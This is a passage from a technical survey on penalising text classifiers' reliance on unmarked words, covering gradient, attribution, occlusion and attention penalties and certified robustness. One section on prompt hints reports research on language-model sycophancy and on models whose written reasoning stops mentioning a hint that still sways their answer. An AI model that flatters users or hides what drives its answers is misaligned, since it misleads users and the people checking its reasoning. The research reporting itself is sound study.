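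Their remedy was to add to each training batch a copy of every text that kept only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens, with the same label. This is the task-loss version of the objective with random marks instead of human ones. Accuracy on the cut-down texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. An insensitivity penalty also trains the classifier on altered copies, so these copies should become familiar in the same way.

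Strange copies don't undermine what a zero penalty means, either. Suppose that two reviews $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical except that one has "Friday" where the other has "Tuesday", and that masking this word turns both into the same copy $x'$. Then, writing $p$ for the probability of a negative label,

$$|p(x_1)-p(x_2)|\le|p(x_1)-p(x')|+|p(x_2)-p(x')|$$

If both terms on the right are zero, the classifier makes the same prediction for both reviews, even if its prediction for $x'$ is arbitrary. But part of the penalty does harm during training, because it pulls good predictions on real text towards poor predictions on broken text.

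Training a classifier on text with missing words complicates its evaluation. When Hase and colleagues did this, comprehensiveness scores often fell, in one comparison by 24 percentage points. Part of the ordinary classifier's higher score had come from its unfamiliarity with such text. Comparing the deletion scores of a penalised classifier and an ordinary one is therefore unfair if only the penalised one has been trained on text with missing words.

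### Random words and fluent substitutes

Replacing every unmarked word with a random one is crude, but it helps show what the marked and unmarked words each contribute. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 film reviews, and it reached 87.8% accuracy on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they replaced all the marked words in the training reviews with noise, accuracy fell by about 11% on films and 29% on Yelp. When they replaced the unmarked words instead, it fell by about 10% on films but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. The unmarked words helped the classifier with film reviews, but what it learned from them did not carry over to Yelp.

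*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* uses gentler changes and far fewer labels. Each experiment starts with 50 labelled film reviews, half of them positive, in which annotators have marked the phrases that justify the label. RoBERTa then makes seven copies of each review, replacing a random 5% of the unmarked words in each copy. The copies keep the original label, and a RoBERTa classifier trains on all 400 texts, including the originals.

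The researchers compared this with training on the 50 reviews alone, on the same reviews repeated until there were 400, and on copies in which any word could change, marked or not. They also trained on the full set of 1,707 reviews. These are the average accuracies, over ten samples of 50 reviews for the smaller sets:

| Training texts | Film reviews (same source) | Tweets | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Amazon |
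|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 repeated to make 400 | 86.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| 50, plus 350 copies with any words changed | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50, plus 350 copies with unmarked words changed | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |

The third row is close to the control that *VisFIS* showed to be necessary, since it makes the same kind of change without using the marks. On film reviews from the same source, random replacement gives about two thirds of the gain over 50 reviews alone. On the four outside sources, the average gain is 0.5 points without the marks and 1.8 points with them. So the marks seem to help mainly on new kinds of text, although several of these accuracies varied by more than that between samples. The two rows may be close because annotators marked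 only about six short phrases per review on average, so most of the randomly replaced words were unmarked anyway.

On tweets, the classifier trained on 50 reviews and their copies beats the one trained on all 1,707 reviews by more than nine points. A classifier trained on 50 reviews without copies also beats the 1,707-review classifier, by six points, so most of the advantage comes from the small training set.

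RoBERTa's substitutes did not always make sense. "I recommended this film a lot" became "I recommended you film a lot", which is garbled but still positive. To protect negations, the researchers told annotators to mark "not great" as a whole. They also limited each marked phrase to three consecutive words, so a phrase like "not in any way great" wouldn't fit. Making 23 copies of each review instead of seven gave no further benefit and reduced accuracy on all the outside sources except Amazon.

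In a second stage, an attribution technique picked out phrases that the classifier relied on, and annotators identified the ones that were not evidence. One was the film title "Soylent Green", which the program replaced with invented titles like "Gang Orange". The researchers also added sentences containing evidence that the classifier had missed. The share of the classifier's sensitivity that came from unmarked words fell from 57% to 43%. However, the corrected classifier had 100 labelled reviews instead of 50, so the comparison doesn't show how much the replacements achieved by themselves.

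### Irrelevant sentences added to the text

Adding a sentence leaves the original words intact and directly tests whether a classifier can ignore text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tried this on models in which an extractor selects some of the text and a predictor receives only that selection. Such a model could in principle discard an added sentence completely.

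Random words and random Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only a point or two. Sentences built to mislead did much more damage. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, the researchers added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the supporting passage. The table gives the drop in score, in points, for an ordinary BERT model and for one of the extractor models:

| Task | Ordinary model | Extractor model | Extractor model also trained on marked evidence |
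|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 12.8 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 7.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 28.1 | 20.6 | 30.0 |
| Beer reviews | 34.3 | 5.8 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 20.2 | 34.8 | – |

The extractor model's score fell less under attack than the ordinary model's on four of the five tasks, but on some of those four it was lower to begin with. On the answer-finding task, the extractor model scored 56.5 with the misleading sentence present, below the ordinary model's 59.1. Under attack, it clearly outscored the ordinary model only on fact-checking and beer reviews.

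When judging cleanliness in hotel reviews, the extractor wrongly selected the adjective in sentences like "My car is dirty" 98.5% of the time. It had learned which words count as evidence but not what those words must describe. A word-level penalty can have the same weakness if annotators always mark "dirty" and the training copies never include a sentence about a dirty car.

Training the extractor on marked evidence (for the answer-finding task, the sentence containing the answer) made it select misleading sentences more often. On fact-checking, with the misleading sentence placed first, the selection rate rose from 56% to 88%. Chen and colleagues then inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and taught the extractor to leave them out. The rate fell to 9% without training on marked evidence and 30% with it, even though the Wikipedia sentences were nothing like the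 misleading ones.

Other researchers trained the extractor on the misleading sentences, telling it which words they had inserted. Across three reading tasks and two base models, this raised scores on attacked texts by about 10 points over ordinary training. Simply adding attacked texts to the training data achieved most of this gain, but the extractor scored 2.4 points higher on average. Using ten times as many attacked texts usually didn't close the gap.

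Human rationales added little. An extractor trained on them alone selected 60% to 92% of the inserted words, compared with 8% to 18% of the other words. Combining the rationales with attacked texts did better than the inserted-word labels in only one of four comparisons, and did clearly worse in another. This is probably because people mark the sentences that address the claim or question, and the misleading sentences imitate those. Rationales on clean texts show where the evidence is, but they include no examples of convincing misleading sentences. The gains also depended on knowing the form of the attack in advance, which developers usually don't.

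### Irrelevant hints in a prompt

Large language models have a related weakness, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the prompt adds "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches the model to answer the same way with and without the hint. In the simplest form, researchers record the model's own answer to the plain question, then train it to give that answer when the hint is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method to raise the rate at which Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy from 67.8% to 79.5%, with no loss of accuracy on plain questions.

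The supervision differs from word-level marks in two ways. First, no one has to mark individual texts, because the researchers wrote the hint and know where it is. This makes training data easy to produce, but it covers only cues that someone has already thought of, whereas a rationale also rules out shortcuts that nobody has noticed, such as "spielberg". Second, the target is the model's own answer instead of a human label, so the training can preserve mistakes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to models they had deliberately made sycophantic, and every kind increased the sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

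Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, examined what models learn from this training. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They tried four methods, which matched the model's answers, its internal activations, its attention patterns or the rate at which it chose the suggested option. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions. On Gemma, they reduced this by about half to more than three quarters.

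The training also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. This drop was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong suggestions, except in one case where the training had barely worked. The models had learned to discount suggestions whether or not they were right. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing training targets according to whether the suggestion was right, but that mostly weakened the training's overall effect. Marking words separately in each text could in principle avoid this problem, as it could for identity terms.

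The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When it came at the end, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training with suggestions in several positions made the answer-matching method work at the end as well, but on Llama it halved the benefit at the beginning. Position also mattered for Chen and colleagues' extractor model, whose answer-finding score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the misleading sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. A program that inserts text for a penalty should therefore vary the text's position.

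Gupta and colleagues also ran a control that trained the models on their own answers to questions without suggestions. On Gemma, this reduced suggestion-following two thirds as much as the answer-matching method did for the type of hint used in training. On Llama, it made the models follow suggestions more. As with the random replacements in film reviews, some of the apparent benefit can come from the extra training itself.

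Matching too much of the output can hide the problem instead of solving it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Models trained to reproduce their entire hint-free response mentioned the hint much less often than before, even though it still influenced them. Matching only how often the model chose the suggested answer largely avoided this. An insensitivity penalty is closer to rate matching because, unlike the training that Ferreira and colleagues studied, it constrains the prediction and leaves the explanation free.

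## Penalising gradients, word scores or attention instead

Most methods that train on human marks leave the unmarked words as they are and either delete the marked words or penalise something inside the classifier, such as its gradients, attribution scores or attention weights. These methods constrain different things, so a classifier can satisfy one penalty and violate another.

### Deleting the marked words

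The linear classifier that Zaidan and colleagues trained was a support vector machine. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with $y\,(w\cdot x)\ge 1-\xi$ for every review $x$, where the slack $\xi\ge0$ allows the classifier to miss the target at a cost. For each contrast example $v$, a copy of the review without one marked phrase, they added the constraint

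$$y\,\bigl(w\cdot x-w\cdot v\bigr)\ge\mu\,(1-\xi')$$

Deleting the phrase must lower the score for the correct label by at least $\mu$, unless the classifier pays for the slack $\xi'$. The full objective is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum\xi+C_{\text{contrast}}\sum\xi'$$

where the two constants set the price of each kind of slack.

Dividing the new constraint by $\mu$ gives it the same form as the ordinary one, with $(x-v)/\mu$ in place of the review. Zaidan and colleagues could therefore add $(x-v)/\mu$ to the training set as an extra example and use standard software. Their features recorded only whether a word occurs, so $x-v$ contains only the words that disappear from the review when the phrase is removed. In effect, they trained on each marked phrase as a very short text with the same label as its review.

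Contrast constraints make the classifier sensitive to marked words, but they don't make it insensitive to unmarked ones. In the review "A dull film, seen on a Friday", "dull" adds 1.5 to the negative score and "Friday" adds 0.8. Deleting "dull" lowers the score by 1.5 whatever the weight of "Friday" is, so a classifier can meet the constraint and still use "Friday" as a shortcut. Conversely, a classifier that gives every text the same probability has an insensitivity penalty of zero but fails every contrast constraint.

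Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022), in *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, adapted the idea to neural networks. They removed every sentence that contained marked words. Write $z$ for the logit of the correct class on the full text, $z_{-r}$ for the logit without those sentences, and $z_r$ for the logit on those sentences alone. They added two terms to the task loss:

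$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(z-z_{-r})}\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(z_r-z_{-r})}\bigr)$$

Both terms shrink as the text without the evidence becomes less convincing, but they never reach zero, so they always reward a larger gap. Wang and colleagues did not also require $z_r$ to exceed $z$, because that would force the remaining text to count against the label even when it is neutral. The method needs two extra predictions per text.

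In the "Friday" example, removing only the word "dull" gives $z-z_{-r}=2.3-0.8=1.5$ and a loss of 0.201, the same as the task loss on the copy with "Friday" neutralised. In a linear model with no constant term, training on the marked words alone is equivalent to training the score to drop when those words are removed. In a deep network the two can differ, because the effect of "dull" may depend on the words around it.

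### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues could have made gradients large at relevant features or small at irrelevant ones. They chose to shrink the irrelevant ones, because a confident classifier should have small gradients even at relevant features and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Apart from a standard penalty on large parameters, their loss for one text is

$$L=-\ln p_y(x)+\lambda\sum_i\left(m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\ln p_k(x)\right)^2$$

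where $i$ runs over the input numbers, $k$ runs over the classes, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 for unmarked inputs.

Penalising the gradient of the summed log probabilities, rather than of the probability itself, gives a much stronger penalty when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the sum's slope with respect to the logit is $1-2p$, while the probability's slope is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.909$ these are −0.818 and 0.083, so after squaring, the penalty on log probabilities is almost a hundred times stronger. But it vanishes at $p=0.5$, where the probability is most sensitive to changes in the logit. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

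The penalty is easiest to interpret when each word has its own input number, as in a word-counting model. The slope at "Friday" is then proportional to the weight of "Friday". The link is weaker with embeddings. If a classifier adds up the embeddings of all the words and takes a weighted sum of the result, the slopes at every position are those same weights, so the penalty can't shrink the influence of "Friday" without also shrinking that of "dull". Doubling every embedding and halving the weights would also cut the penalty to a quarter without changing any predictions. A deep network can have different slopes at different positions, but it can still lower the penalty by rescaling its embeddings.

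Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because validation data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so validation accuracy may be highest without a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommended increasing $\lambda$ until the two loss terms are about equal in size. In one of their image experiments, raising it much further left the classifier no better than random guessing.

On text, they tested only a version without human marks. They trained a classifier to separate posts from an atheist and a Christian discussion group, marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained again and repeated the process. The most influential words changed and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable.

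Training requires second derivatives because it differentiates a penalty that already contains derivatives. The penalty also constrains the slope only at the training text, so the output can still change sharply a short distance away.

### Penalising integrated gradients

Integrated gradients add up slopes along a path instead of using the slope at one point. The path is a straight line from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the text $x$, and the score of input number $i$ is

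$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding numbers. The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the total change in the output.

Suppose the baseline for the "Friday" review has a logit of zero, and so a probability of 0.5. Along the path the logit rises steadily to 2.3, and "Friday" contributes 0.8 of that 2.3. Its score is therefore $0.8/2.3$ of the total rise in probability, or 0.142, and the score for "dull" is 0.267. The gradient estimate for "Friday" at the full text was 0.066. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't lower the score, because the score multiplies each slope by the distance moved.

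Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, added the penalty $\lambda\sum_i(a_i-t_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is token $i$'s attribution score and $t_i$ is the score the developer wants it to have. They set the target to zero for identity terms such as "gay" and left all other words unconstrained. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments. The penalty lowered the predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic from 0.915 to 0.141, while the probability for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

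They also tested the network on sentences made from templates, such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …", with different identity terms filled in. For each term, they measured how far its rate of false alarms was from the overall rate. The penalty reduced the sum of these differences from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing all identity terms with one special token reduced the sum to zero, but lowered the F1 score on real comments from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

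The penalty clearly neutralised the chosen words, but these came from a fixed list, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Avci acknowledged the same problem with insults. They suggested penalising the scores of all words that people don't annotate as relevant, which would use human marks on each text, but they did not test this.

They did try raising the scores of known toxic words, with a target of 1. When they trained on 5% of the data, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. A target of 1 is often impossible to meet, because the scores in a comment can't add up to more than 1. If a comment contains two toxic words, both can reach the target only if the other words' scores total −1 or less.

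The method slows training. When Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 points on the path, training took 30 minutes instead of one. With 10 points, it took six minutes. A word can also score zero while the model's output is still sensitive to it along the path, because positive slopes on one part of the path can cancel negative slopes on another.

### Penalising contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores chosen words without using gradients. It splits each layer's output into a part $\beta$ that comes from those words and a remainder $\gamma$, so the final logits are $\beta+\gamma$. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalised $\lambda\lVert\beta-t\rVert_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute differences between $\beta$ and a target $t$, set to zero for words that the network should ignore. The method can also score a group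 of words together, so a developer can penalise a combination.

To test it on text, they planted shortcuts in short film reviews. In one version, every positive training review contained the word "text" and every negative one contained "video". In the others, they rewrote existing words so that "the" and "a", or "he" and "she", each appeared in only one class. They trained a recurrent network, which reads words in order, and tested it on reviews without the planted pattern:

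| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" in every review | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test reviews with one of the pronouns, which appeared in about 2% of the training reviews. The gains are large, but the comparison includes no network trained on the original reviews, so we can't tell how much of the harm from the shortcuts the penalty undid. Rieger and colleagues also chose the shortcuts themselves and knew exactly which words to penalise.

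Rieger and colleagues compared their method, which uses contextual decomposition, with the gradient penalty only on images. When a grey patch in a corner revealed the label during training, contextual decomposition reached 97.2% accuracy and the gradient penalty 99.0%. When the colour of a handwritten digit revealed the label, and the test images reversed the colours, contextual decomposition reached 31.0% and the gradient penalty only 0.2%. Colour and shape share the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. They instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. A shortcut in text can be equally hard to isolate if it lies in a combination of words.

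Contextual decomposition needs no second derivatives, but it was slower than the gradient penalty when Rieger and colleagues timed both on a small image network. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for ordinary training, and contextual decomposition used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues expect it to be faster when developers train only the last layers of a network. It also needs a separate splitting rule for each type of layer, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks such as BERT.

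### Penalising occlusion scores

Occlusion is close to leave-one-out, but it masks a word instead of deleting it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used it to make BERT less sensitive to 25 group identifiers, including "muslim", "gay" and "women". Let $s(x)$ be the logit for hate speech minus the logit for harmless text, and let $x\setminus w$ be the text with the word $w$ masked. They penalised

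$$\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2,\qquad\phi(w)=s(x)-s(x\setminus w)$$

where $w$ runs over the identifiers in the text. This is an insensitivity penalty that measures distance by the squared logit difference and changes one listed word at a time. Like leave-one-out, it misses identifiers that can stand in for each other, so a post that names two groups may escape the penalty.

Their main method, sampling and occlusion, also varies the context by using a language model to replace the words near the identifier. It measures the effect of masking the identifier in each new context, and during training $\phi(w)$ is the average over five such contexts. The penalty therefore targets an identifier's effect across many contexts, and the classifier can still learn that particular combinations of words are hateful.

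Kennedy and colleagues trained on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They then tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, treating all of them as harmless. A classifier that never predicts hate speech would get 100% on the articles, so the F1 score on Gab posts matters too:

| Training method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
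|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identifiers removed from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Occlusion penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\alpha=1$ | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The plain occlusion penalty did little better than removing the words. Sampling and occlusion with $\alpha=1$ reduced false alarms as much and lowered F1 less. One pass through the data took about 5 minutes for ordinary BERT, 13 with plain occlusion and 20 with sampling and occlusion.

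A replication supports plain occlusion, the simpler method, more than sampling and occlusion, the main one. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reused the code on the Gab data. With plain occlusion, accuracy on the news articles rose from 70.5% to 90.2%, though F1 again fell somewhat. With sampling and occlusion at $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy rose only to 74.6%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4% with $\alpha=1$, but Purohit and colleagues found a fall from 91.9% to 90.9%.

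### Training attention to match the marks

Attention regularisation trains the classifier to put its attention weights on the words that people marked as important. It adds $\lambda$ times a measure of the difference between the weights and the marks to the task loss. The network already computes the weights when it makes a prediction, so the penalty doesn't need altered copies of the text or second derivatives.

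BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. Most studies therefore supervise the attention weights that this token gives to the words. BERT computes attention in several layers, each with several parallel attention mechanisms, called heads, that have their own weights. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that supervise all heads in all layers, some heads in every layer, or only the final layer.

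In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tested which attention heads to supervise. Their classifier decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their marks came from people's explanations of the labels. They supervised each head of the final layer separately, ranked the heads by how much this helped, and then tried supervising different numbers of the best ones, finding that three worked best. The standard BERT has 144 heads, so this penalty acts directly on about 2% of them. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method that supervises the average over heads. This constraint is looser because the average can match the marks even if no single head does.

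The marks are zeros and ones, but attention weights sum to one, so the marks must first be converted into a target distribution. Take the review "A very dull film", with "very dull" marked. Dividing each mark by the number of marked words gives the target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Some studies apply a softmax to the marks instead, which gives (0.134, 0.366, 0.366, 0.134). A classifier that matches the softmax target perfectly still puts 27% of its attention on unmarked words. In a 200-word review with ten marked words, that share rises to 87%, which is close to spreading attention evenly.

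Write $a_i$ for the attention on word $i$, $d_i$ for its target and $R$ for the set of marked words. Four common losses, leaving aside constants such as division by the length of the text, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{squared error}&=\sum_i(a_i-d_i)^2\\
\text{KL divergence}&=\sum_i d_i\ln\frac{d_i}{a_i}\\
\text{order loss}&=\sum_{i\in R}\min\left(\frac{a_i}{\max_{j\notin R}a_j}-1,\;0\right)^2\\
\text{attention mass}&=\sum_{i\notin R}a_i
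\end{aligned}$$

The table gives their values for three attention patterns on "A very dull film", using the target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0):

| Loss | Attention (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | Attention (0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.2) | Attention (0.01, 0.02, 0.96, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.442 |
| KL divergence | 0.570 | 0.347 | 1.283 |
| Order loss | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention mass | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

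Squared error and KL divergence are highest for the last pattern, although 98% of its attention is on marked words, because their target gives "very" and "dull" equal shares. KL divergence is especially high when a marked word gets almost no attention. Attention mass doesn't depend on how the marked words share their attention, but it penalises any attention on unmarked words. Order loss is zero once every marked word gets at least as much attention as the highest unmarked word, as in the middle pattern, where a quarter of the attention is still on unmarked words.

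*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced order loss for gradients. The marks came from a list of strongly emotional words, so they missed useful words like "but" and included words that hardly mattered in a particular sentence. Equal targets for the marked words would have forced the classifier to treat them all alike and ignore every other word. Order loss lets useful unmarked words have some influence, but it still requires unhelpful marked words to outrank them. Huang and colleagues therefore skipped the penalty on some sentences at random, with a probability equal to the share of the total gradient already on marked words.

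In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied order loss and five other losses to both attention and gradient-based scores. One was the Huber loss, which switches from squared to absolute error once the error exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at 1, but their scores and marks lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is always half the squared error.

All these losses constrain which words the classifier attends to, but not what information the vectors at those words carry. A classifier can therefore match the marks exactly while the vector at "dull" carries information that earlier layers took from "Friday". Attention rollout is one way to cover the earlier layers, because it combines the attention weights of all the layers into one score per word. Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers with attention rollout as well as with final-layer attention.

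### The penalties side by side

The last two columns show whether training needs second derivatives and whether the penalty constrains the classifier at a single point or over a wider set of inputs.

| Method | What it penalises | Second derivatives | Inputs that it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity penalty | A change in the prediction when unmarked words change | No | A neighbourhood of altered copies |
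| Contrast examples | Too small a drop in the score when marked words disappear | No | The text and copies without marked words |
| Gradient penalty | Steep slopes at unmarked words | Yes | One point, the text itself |
| Integrated gradients | Scores that differ from their targets | Yes | Points on a line from the baseline to the text |
| Contextual decomposition | The contribution of chosen words to the logits | No | One point |
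| Occlusion | A change in the logits when one listed word is masked | No | The text and one copy per listed word |
| Sampling and occlusion | The same change, averaged over sampled contexts | No | A neighbourhood of sampled contexts |
| Attention regularisation | A mismatch between attention and the marks | No | One point |
| Order loss on gradients | Marked words with smaller slopes than the steepest unmarked word | Yes | One point |

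## Random, worst-case and certified changes

To make a classifier insensitive to changes in the unmarked words, developers can draw altered copies at random, search for the most damaging change, or calculate a limit that no change can exceed. Heo and colleagues compared all of these on images, using the task-loss version of the objective. In its ideal form, their loss for one input is

$$L=\ell\bigl(p(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(p(x+m\odot\varepsilon),y\bigr)$$

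The radius $\kappa$ is the most that any single unmarked number may change, and the maximum is the highest loss that changes within this limit can cause. Nobody has an efficient way to compute this maximum exactly for a large deep network, so every practical method approximates it.

### Random samples

The simplest approach replaces the maximum with an average over a few copies with Gaussian noise added to their unmarked numbers. Each copy requires one extra forward and backward pass through the network. The weakness of this approach is that random changes are rarely very damaging.

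Suppose a linear model gives the same weight $w$ to each of the $D$ numbers that represent unmarked words. Randomly raising or lowering each number by $\kappa$ typically changes the output by about $\kappa|w|\sqrt{D}$, because most of the changes cancel. In the worst case, all the numbers move in the same direction and the output changes by $\kappa|w|D$. BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so a 200-word review with ten marked words has about 146,000 numbers for the unmarked words if each word is one token. The worst-case change in output is then about 380 times as large as a typical random one.

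### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the network's gradients to look for a damaging change:

1. Start from the original input.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each unmarked number.
3. Move every unmarked number a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number has moved further than $\kappa$, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
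5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then train on the resulting copy.

In the earlier example of two unmarked numbers with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, random noise typically changed the output by 0.05. If each number can move by up to 0.1, PGD raises the first and lowers the second, which changes the output by $0.1\times(0.3+0.4)=0.07$. The gap between the random and worst-case changes is small because there are only two numbers.

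Heo and colleagues used seven repetitions, and training on skin images took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training. PGD can also stop at a change that is more harmful than similar changes but not the most harmful overall, so it may underestimate the possible damage. Text adds another difficulty because the altered vectors usually don't match any real word.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation doesn't search at all. It gives each unmarked number a range and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for the centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ of each range:

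$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

Suppose a unit computes $3x_1-2x_2+1$, with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.2$, and each input can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The output range has centre 2.1 and radius $0.3+0.2=0.5$, so the output must lie between 1.6 and 2.6. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to both ends of this range gives the new bounds.

At the final layer, Heo and colleagues combine the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the others, and compute the loss from those. Suppose the negative logit of a negative review lies between 1.2 and 3.0 and its positive logit between −0.4 and 0.9. The probability of the correct label is then at least

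$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.2-0.9)}}=0.574$$

This is above one half, so no permitted change can flip the prediction. This kind of guarantee is called a certificate. On the skin images, training with these bounds took only 2.2 times as long as ordinary training.

However, the interval method often gives ranges that are much too wide. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors build up with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

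In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues adapted interval bounds to text. For each word, they built the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its permitted substitutes. If "Friday" has the vector (0.8, 0.1), "Tuesday" (0.2, 0.3) and "Netflix" (0.5, −0.4), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from −0.4 to 0.3 in the second. A single calculation then covers every combination of substitutes. The median film review in their data had $10^{31}$ such combinations. The box also contains points that match none of the words, such as (0.8, 0.3), which makes the bounds looser.

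When an attacker could replace any word in a film review with a similar one, simple networks were 8% accurate after ordinary training, 35% after training on altered copies and 75% after training with interval bounds. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 41%, 71% and 75%. Training on altered copies probably worked better on this task because the attacker could change only one short sentence, which left far fewer combinations to cover.

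This experiment used no human marks. To turn the method into an insensitivity penalty, developers could keep the marked words fixed and allow a wider range of substitutes for the others. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth.

Attention is part of the difficulty because it scores pairs of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other, and both can change at once. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when each coordinate of these vectors can vary within its own range, even with two tokens, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. If each token can only be replaced by substitutes from a list, an efficient method can find the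 exact worst case for a single attention head. Ataei also developed bounds that were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than standard ones on the heads of GPT-2, an early language model. These bounds cover one head at a time, so they don't yet provide a way to train or certify a whole classifier.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A gradient penalty constrains slopes only at the training texts. Suppose the output depends on one unmarked number $u$ as

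$$f(u)=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\cos 2\pi u\bigr)$$

and $u$ is a whole number in every training text. The slope is zero at all of those points, but the output rises from 0 to 1 as $u$ goes from 0 to 0.5.

A smoother function could not do this. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $M$, the output can change by at most $Md^2/2$ within a distance $d$ of a point where the slope is zero. In this example $M$ is about 19.7, so the limit at a distance of 0.5 is about 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. With $M=0.1$, the limit at the same distance would be 0.0125.

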